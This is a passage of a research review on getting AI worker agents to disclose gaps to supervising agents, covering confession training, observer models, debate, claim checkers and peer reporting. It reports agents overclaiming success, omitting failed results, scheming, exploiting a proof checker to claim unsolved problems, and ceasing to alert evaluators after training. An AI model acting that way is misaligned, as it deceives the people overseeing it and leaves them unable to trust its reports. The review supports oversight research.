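The answer can remain misleading, so a supervising agent would have to receive the confession too. The method also needs a grader that can recognise an honest confession. If the grader can't tell that the worker skipped the test, a false confession earns the same point as a true one. Confessions also can't reveal gaps that the model never noticed.

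Lee and colleagues (2026), cited by Golchin and Wetter, extended earlier work on training models to report on themselves. They trained agents to report their own scheming by calling a tool, which reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) argues that a model can sincerely give a wrong account of its behaviour, and that confession training covers only one kind of report. The researchers trained the assistant's own model, Qwen3.6-27B, to play a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The observer's answers don't enter the assistant's conversation.

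To create training questions, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and asked the observer to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction. They also asked the observer to predict the assistant's responses, then checked the predictions against what the assistant wrote. The observer could therefore earn rewards only for being right about the assistant, not for helping it finish a task.

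The researchers compared methods of detecting misbehaviour such as flattery, cheating on tests and lying. The table gives the chance that each method rated a random example of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random example without it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 77.6% |
| Having another model read the transcript | 82.8% |
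| Asking an assistant with general honesty training | 86.4% |
| Asking an assistant trained to answer questions about itself | 87.7% |
| Asking the separate observer | 90.7% |

Larger models trained on the same questions scored only 64.7% and 68.4%, so the observer seems to have benefited from sharing the assistant's internal workings. That limits its use, because a supervising agent built on another company's model couldn't add an observer, though the developer of the worker's model could train one.

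The results are also less impressive for overclaiming. The observer made its largest gains in detecting flattery and the influence of a model's values on its estimates. It only matched the best existing method on the test closest to overclaiming, a collection of false statements that included claims to have run code. The comparison didn't include OpenAI's confession method, and it measured how well people could detect misbehaviour rather than how often a worker would report it without being asked.

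### Training models to admit failure

Developers can also reward admissions in the main report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes training the model on tasks it couldn't complete and rewarding it for admitting this. This addresses the possibility raised earlier that models have trained only on tasks they could finish.

The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. This doesn't show that OpenAI's training had no effect, because an otherwise identical model without the training might have done even worse, and nobody has made that comparison. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.6 differently from GPT-5.

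The tasks also differ. In an impossible task, the model eventually meets an obstacle that it can learn to report, but nothing stops it when it leaves a file unopened. Training on impossible tasks may not teach a model to compare the files it received with the files it read. A model can also learn to admit one kind of problem but not another. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported a missing file but usually didn't report a broken reading tool.

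Later training can also change how often a model admits failure, even if nobody intends it to. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that already admitted about two thirds of its failures on a task of combining four numbers to reach a target. They then trained it 20 times with the same method, rewarding it only for solving the problem.

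The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the task, solving 34% to 49% of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. Half admitted failure more often than the starting model did, and half less often. In this experiment, training that ignored admissions made them more or less frequent largely by chance.

Even rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic could change how candid a model became in training. When researchers kept the data and random choices the same and changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. One version of a model could therefore be much less candid than the last, with little change in its task scores to warn the developer. A 32-billion-parameter model also varied widely over eight training runs, but smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same spread.

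Feng and colleagues discuss two remedies, one of which is for developers to reward models directly for admitting failure. In their programming tests, this raised or restored reporting as long as the model still sometimes admitted failure.

Developers can also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour when it fails. This roughly halved the standard deviation between runs of the small model, though the model solved fewer problems. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter version, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent failures fell from 21% to 2%. The penalty preserves an existing tendency to admit failure, so it would be of little use for a model that never had one.

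Another test, relevant to report fields, used the small model, which had learned to start a new paragraph before admitting failure. When the researchers inserted that paragraph break, the model admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that its answer was wrong didn't make its reporting more consistent, but supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. The lack of a place to make the admission may have limited its reporting more than a lack of evidence did. Other factors limited reporting in other tasks and formats, so developers can't rely on the same cue everywhere.

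### Rewarding useful private facts

All of these methods reward or preserve honesty about a model's own behaviour. In the multi-agent training mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the escalation tickets) instead rewarded agents for telling their teammates useful facts. Their October 2026 method measures how much each fact helps the team find the right answer.

The training task is a table that rates four options on five attributes, with each rating being poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1). The best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, and the agents exchange messages before choosing. After each message, a program calculates the probability that each listener should assign to the correct option. It combines these probabilities into a measure called team surprisal:

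S = −Σ log₂ P(correct option, given what agent i knows)

The sum runs over all agents, and a lower value means the team is closer to the answer. The basic reward for sharing a fact is the amount by which it lowers S. Suppose a rating raises one listener's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 and another's from 1/8 to 1/2. Their surprisal falls by 1 bit and 2 bits respectively, so the reward is 3 bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows brings no reward.

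An agent could exploit this measure by inventing a helpful rating. To prevent this, the program rewards a statement only if it is correct and the speaker has evidence for it, and penalises fabricated statements. A fact can mislead temporarily, as when the best option has one poor rating, so the program doesn't penalise agents for sharing such facts. It gives separate rewards for asking useful questions and for using what others have said.

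Chen and colleagues then tested the models on HiddenBench, which they hadn't seen in training:

| Model | Private facts stated | Correct group decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5% → 74.3% | 64.2% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5% → 33.9% | 64.6% → 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.9% → 15.3% | 33.9% → 40.0% |

After training, all three models disclosed more and were more accurate, but they still left many facts unmentioned. If each of four facts independently has a 74.3% chance of being stated, at least one will be missing from about 70% of discussions, compared with 78% before training.

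This helps explain why the share of conversations labelled "information withholding" under MAST barely changed, from 18.5% before training to 18.7% after. An agent can share more facts and still leave out enough for the conversation to get that label.

Decisions probably improved in part because agents ignored others' input in fewer conversations (22.8%, down from 26.3%). Training that rewarded only the final group decision also helped, though usually less than the information rewards did. For Gemma, though, it produced slightly better HiddenBench decisions (41.2% against 40.0%).

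In a separate test that divided data among agents, more of the trained agents shared all their data (65.4% for Qwen3-8B, up from 55.3%), and fewer messages contained only a result. Sharing the data would also help a supervising agent, because it could check a worker's calculation instead of trusting the total.

The method hasn't been applied to gaps in an agent's own work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks lack a complete table for calculating the value of a fact. A transcript could partly replace that table by showing which files a worker didn't open, but it wouldn't show how much those files matter to the decision. The agents in this training also had no reason to hide their facts, whereas a worker that admits it skipped a test may have to do more work.

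### Who should a subagent inform?

Disclosure duties for AI agents have so far been proposed but not tested. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to AI. Kolt asks whether an AI agent must inform its user about its activities, and whether it may delegate them to other agents. Together, these questions raise the issue of whether a subagent owes disclosure only to the agent that created it or also to the human they both work for.

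A worker that owes disclosure only to the agent that created it has done its duty once it mentions a skipped test in its report. But Xie and colleagues found that supervising agents often drop the caveats they receive, so the human may never hear about the skipped test.

If the subagent must also disclose gaps to the human, software could copy its "checks not run" field into the final report without letting the supervising agent edit it. This would keep the supervising agent from dropping a warning, but it would pass on a false "none" just as reliably. Twenty subagents with five gaps each would also give the human 100 entries to read, and a serious gap could be hard to find among the minor ones. As a compromise, the supervising agent could summarise the entries while the originals remain available to the human.

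Enforcement would be difficult under either arrangement. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may not work well for AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. A court can order an employee who conceals something to pay damages, but a subagent has no money and may exist for only a few minutes. In practice, a legal duty would have to fall on the companies that build or use these systems, and they would need to decide which gaps a subagent must report and to whom.

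## Do structured challenge and independent checks bring gaps out?

The worker decides what goes in a disclosure form. A supervising agent that doubts the answers can challenge them, either by questioning the worker or by having other agents argue about the report. It can also check the report against the record of the work, without involving the worker. A challenge brings out only what some agent in the discussion knows or works out, but a check can find a gap the worker never noticed, if the record shows it.

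The evidence on both methods is indirect. Most experiments on structured challenge used agents of equal rank answering questions with known answers, and the main test of record checking used reports to human developers.

### Challenging a report about an untested feature

In an invented example, a worker agent adds a feature that lets customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet. The worker reports, "The download feature is finished and all 40 tests pass." The tests cover how the program adds up an invoice. None of them opens a downloaded file, and the worker never opened one either.

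In a cross-examination, the supervising agent asks narrow questions that build on each other. It might ask which test opens a downloaded file. If the worker answers that none does, the supervising agent can ask whether the worker opened one by hand, and then which kinds of invoice it tried. By the third answer, the worker has admitted that nobody has tested the download, a gap it had not mentioned. The worker could lie and name a test, but the supervising agent can look that test up. A vague question such as "The download works, right?" would probably get a yes.

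In a debate, several agents each say whether the feature is ready and why. They read each other's answers, reconsider and answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote or a separate judge decides. A debater that has read the tests could object that none of them covers the download. If the debaters have only the worker's one-sentence report, they can argue about whether it sounds plausible but can't check whether it is true.

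A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not it agrees with that view. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a prompt for this role in groups that are choosing between job applicants. The model identifies the group's current favourite, picks a rival and gives strong reasons for it without inventing facts. In the invoice case, the favourite is releasing the feature and the rival is holding it back. The advocate could point out that the report doesn't mention anyone opening a file, but another agent would still have to find out whether anyone did.

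### Questions that drew an admission

The closest evidence on cross-examination comes from developers who challenged coding agents. In Yang and colleagues' miscounted-task case, the user asked how the number of pending tasks had jumped from 6 to 14, and the agent listed the folder and corrected the count. In the wrong-repository case, the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts, and the agent eventually found its mistake.

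Both users had noticed something specific to ask about, but a supervising agent given a tidy summary may not notice anything. These cases also don't show how often questioning works, because Yang and colleagues collected only faults that the agent conceded.

Pressure can also make an agent abandon a true statement. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models gave up correct answers when a debate partner objected with invalid arguments. A worker that had tested the download properly might back down if the supervising agent merely sounded doubtful. Asking for the name of the test and its output is safer than asking whether the worker is sure, because the supervising agent can verify them.

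### Debate can remove useful disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether 600 short programs were correct. The models first gave their verdicts without seeing each other's. In each of three further rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. Shu determined which programs were correct by running a full set of tests on each one.

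The table covers the 291 programs for which all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous panels | Panels split 4–3 | Verdicts changed since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% | 10 | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

The panel became almost unanimous after one round, but its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority the judge had just seen.

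The judges' arguments explained little of the rise in unanimity during debate. When Shu showed the judges each other's verdicts without any reasoning, unanimity rose 91.5% as much as in the full debate. Asking each judge to reconsider alone produced 79.6% of the rise, and showing them random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69%. A supervising agent could therefore lose much of its reviewers' disagreement just by asking them to reconsider.

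Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented in about two thirds of the cases the panel got wrong. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so a supervising agent looking for split votes would have had no warning of these errors.

Debate also made it harder for a test to correct the panel. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. One replacement can change the outcome only if the vote is 4–3, because a 7–0 panel would still decide 6–1. Across 2,037 such replacements, the tests corrected eight decisions before the debate and none after any round. The benefit before the debate was small, but the results still support running tests and recording separate verdicts before any discussion.

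The dropped programs were more contested than those that remained, so these figures describe relatively easy cases. Most of the unreadable verdicts came from one judge, and the pattern was the same when Shu removed that judge from the panel. The judges assessed code, not a worker's account of what it had done.

A supervising agent can't easily repair a bad debate by reading it afterwards. Shu cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read the full log of each debate and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and overall results got slightly worse. A more cautious method, trained to decide when to overrule, was right in 81.2% of its reversals.

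### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of gaps. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given gap only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all miss the same gaps, 30% will still go unnoticed, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Shu cites research showing that panels of language models act like much smaller panels because their errors coincide. Agents running on the same model seem especially likely to share blind spots. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) say earlier studies found that debate among identical agents doesn't by itself make the majority more accurate. According to *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), previous work attributes much of the apparent benefit of debate to voting,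 which the agents could have done before the debate started.

### When a lone dissenter can persuade the others

Some studies do find that discussion improves decisions. Mansuri and colleagues explain the conflicting results with a model that has three rates. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate, a, is how often an agent that does this also adopts that answer privately. The net correction rate, γ, is how strongly agents that see disagreement move towards the right answer rather than away from it.

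If only a few agents begin with the right answer, each round multiplies their share of the group by approximately

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority therefore grows only if c is below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate is about 55%. The minority grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold 70%.

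The threshold exists only when each agent hears from at least three others. When an agent hears from only one other, there is no majority to outvote that one, so a single correct statement carries more weight. This suggests that a supervising agent should question its workers separately, although Mansuri and colleagues didn't test supervision.

One study tested nine models on hidden-profile tasks. In each round, agents gave a public answer and a private one that they were told nobody would see. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effects. Models that reason before answering stayed above their critical rate whatever the instruction. They withheld less disagreement, but they readily adopted the majority's answer in private. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful.

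In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to state every disagreement helped only GPT-4o-mini, though forcing them to withhold every disagreement almost eliminated the benefit of discussion. The reasoning models also shared evidence selectively, favouring facts that supported their own choice. A worker with the same habit would report the tests that passed and leave out the one it skipped.

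In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents answered questions that depend on an intermediate fact, such as which country a question about a capital city refers to. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer based on a different intermediate fact. In all four models tested, the internal activity of agents that gave in still represented the original fact. An agent can therefore change its answer without losing the information behind its first one, so it makes sense to save the first answer before the agent sees anyone else's.

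### Assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers have studied dissent in human groups for decades. Schwenk combined experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis, and Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned with sincere dissent in 2001. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises the wider research as showing that criticism can lead to better and more creative decisions. However, people who have to argue for something they don't believe may raise superficial or unpersuasive objections. The paper also cites a study in which a language model acting as devil's advocate improved human teams' risk predictions under some conditions.

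The difference between assigned and sincere dissent is a reason for supervisors to look for an agent that has an actual doubt. A worker that knows it skipped the download test can name the missing evidence, while an agent appointed to criticise the report has to guess what might be wrong.

The HiddenBench paper, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested assigned dissent in groups of four AI agents on three hidden-profile tasks. The researchers told none, some or all of the agents in each group to take an adversarial stance. The table shows the accuracy of the agents' choices after discussion.

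| Model | No dissenters | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Assigning one agent to dissent doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's by about two thirds. Gemini's agents had pooled their information well without help, and the assigned dissent seems to have disrupted this. Three tasks are too few to establish which models need a dissenter, but they show that assigning one can reduce accuracy.

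A more specific procedure worked for every model tested. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and any remaining uncertainty before voting. In a separate condition, the software added everything each agent knew to that agent's first message. Both tests used 18 tasks.

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Facts and one objection | Software shares everything |
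|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | Not tested |

The procedure asked for facts as well as an objection, so we can't tell how much the objection contributed. The last column is encouraging for supervision because it shows that these agents could use the missing facts once they had them. The nearest equivalent for a supervising agent would be software that gives it the relevant part of a worker's transcript without asking the worker to choose it.

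### Checking a report claim by claim

A record check starts by splitting the report into statements that the record can support or contradict. The invoice report contains two. The first is that all 40 tests pass, which the record supports. The checker can confirm this by reading the latest test output and making sure that the worker didn't edit the code afterwards. The second is that the download feature is finished. The checker has to look for evidence that the download works, and would find that no test opens a file, so this claim goes beyond the evidence.

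*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that makes these steps explicit. Each claim is listed with the type of evidence it needs and where that evidence should be. If the claim is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, a program compares it with the stored value. If it requires interpretation, a separate model receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the rest of the report can't influence it. If the system can't retrieve the cited source, it rejects the claim and returns the reason.

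### How well a detector works on real reports

Yang and colleagues built a claim checker called FaithDetector and tried it on the coding reports they had sampled from everyday use. It receives a report and the conversation and tool records that preceded it, but nothing from afterwards. It labels each claim as faithful or unfaithful and quotes the evidence. The researchers gave it guidance based on the kinds of false claim they had found earlier, such as claims based on evidence from the wrong version.

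They ran it on 419 reports and compared it with a baseline that used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and the same records. The baseline received only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The scores cover 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
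| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, which for FaithDetector is 90.9% (421 of 463). Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags, 87.0% (421 of 484). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 88.9% for unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.2%, and the average of the two is the macro-F1 score, 93.06%. The baseline scored 80.42%, about 13 points lower.

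Macro-F1 is more informative than the share of correct labels because most claims are faithful. A detector that never flagged anything would label 79% of the claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

A supervising agent with a general instruction to look for false claims would resemble the baseline, which missed 40% of them. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, but the baseline missed it. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In another case, the claim was that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does create it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

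These results are much better than in Advani's customer-service tests, where the judges could barely tell false claims of success from true ones. FaithDetector uses a newer model and checks specific claims instead of judging whether a whole conversation succeeded, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered. Yang and colleagues also didn't test which parts of FaithDetector made it better than the baseline.

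### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

Another approach is to organise the record so a reviewer can find the relevant part. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its transcript. A model then groups the entries into units, such as a command with its output, and into phases, such as inspecting or validating. It adds labelled links showing which action produced a file, which test checked it and which evidence supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the report and follow the links back to the original entries.

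In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. After the first tests passed, the agent examined how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and ran another test. Its final status reported one passing run, but LEDGER showed which test had covered which behaviour. In the invoice example, LEDGER could show 40 passing tests with none linked to the download.

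Kim and colleagues present two demonstrations but no accuracy figures. A model groups and links the entries, so a missing link could be the model's mistake rather than a gap in the work. They therefore treat the links as a guide and keep the original entries available to the reviewer.

The form of a system's records may affect how well an agent can audit its claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three AI research systems and altered 25 of them to inflate the results. Auditing agents then used each system's records to look for the false claims. DiscoveryAgent's own auditor was more accurate than the coding agents that audited the other two systems, one of which kept its logs, code and data in an unstructured folder. But the auditors differed as well as the records, so better records may not be the whole explanation.

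### Gaps that a record check misses

A checker that starts from a report's claims can't find a gap the report never mentions. Wang and colleagues describe a builder running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that was improving an existing agent. The builder reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks whose scores had fallen in the version it delivered. A claim checker could catch the false claim about zero scores but not the four declines, because the report made no claim about them.

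To find omissions like these, the checker has to start from the assignment. It can list what the worker had to do and search the transcript for each item, much as Smyth and colleagues compared the files agents received with the files they read. In the invoice case, it would look for any command that opened a downloaded file. This works only if the assignment is precise, and "add a download feature" doesn't specify which kinds of invoice the worker should try.

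Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding workers only for avoiding false claims could make omissions more common, because a worker that says less has fewer claims to get wrong. They suggest testing reporting scores on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work but different scores for the report.

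Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the disputed claims they collected because the records were too incomplete to establish what state the work had been in. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a log with its end cut off can still look valid. The checker therefore needs a separate record of how long the log should be, and should never count "could not tell" as a pass.

Records kept outside the worker's control are more useful here. In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues checked agents' claims about their actions against logs of the actual effects and the files produced. They found at least one contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs in which the builder delivered an agent. Finding errors that no test has exposed still requires new tests.

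### Reports from other workers

Other workers can sometimes see a problem before the supervising agent does. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to write proofs for 71 mathematical problems. They shared a research board, a library of accepted proofs, private messages and a channel for reporting bugs.

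The agents had solved 37 problems when one of them found a weakness in the software that checked the proofs. The exploit spread through the shared library and private messages, and within about 27 minutes agents had used it to claim the other 34 problems. Fourteen agents cheated, including five that had followed the rules at first. Another 24 raised the alarm, and 62 never learned of the cheating.

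Nearly two thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating reported it, although nobody had told them to. One agent lost a problem to a suspicious proof, investigated it, warned others and filed bug reports. Several agents proposed ways to fix the checker. But nobody was monitoring the complaints channel in real time, and the agents could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem.

This is a single experiment, and the agents were reporting other agents' misconduct rather than gaps in their own work. They could also inspect each other's proofs in the library, whereas an agent that never opens a file leaves its peers nothing to inspect.

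Models also differ in how willing they are to report a peer. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked alongside a peer that cheated. Of the agents that expected an auditor, 31.0% mentioned the cheating in their final reports, compared with 29.0% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between models was far larger, with Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet mentioning the cheating in 87% to 97% of their reports and the other models in at most 20%.

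Training can also remove the habit of reporting. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents rewarded in training for their group's results. In one set of safety tests, at least one agent reported to the evaluations team in 77% of runs early in training, but in 3% or fewer from step 150. In nearly every run until step 180, agents still considered in their written reasoning whether to alert the team, so between steps 150 and 180 they usually thought of reporting but didn't do it. Developers who want workers to report on each other would need to measure how often they do so after each round of training.

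### Costs and coverage

None of these studies compared all the remedies on the same reports, so the costs below are only a rough guide.

| Remedy | Main cost | Gaps it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | A few messages | Gaps the worker knows of or can find by looking again | The worker may lie or give in to pressure |
| Debate | An answer from every agent in every round | Gaps that at least one debater has evidence of | Agents may follow the majority |
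| Devil's advocate | At least one extra agent | Missing evidence that a critical reader can spot | It may disrupt a group that is working well |
| Checking the report's claims | Reading the relevant records | False or unsupported claims | It misses gaps the report leaves out |
| Checking the assignment | A list of required work and a search for each item | Work that the worker never did | It needs a precise assignment and a complete record |
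| Running new tests | Repeating or extending the work | Errors that nobody noticed | It finds only what the tests cover |
| Peer reports | A monitored channel and time to investigate | Problems visible in shared work | Peers may not see the problem or report it |

Debate is hard to justify as a first step. Shu's panel gave seven verdicts on each program before the debate and 28 by the end, with almost no gain in accuracy. In the invoice example, one search of the transcript for a command that opens a downloaded file would reveal the gap. The transcript might not show why the worker hadn't tested the download, but the supervising agent could then ask it and have it run the test.
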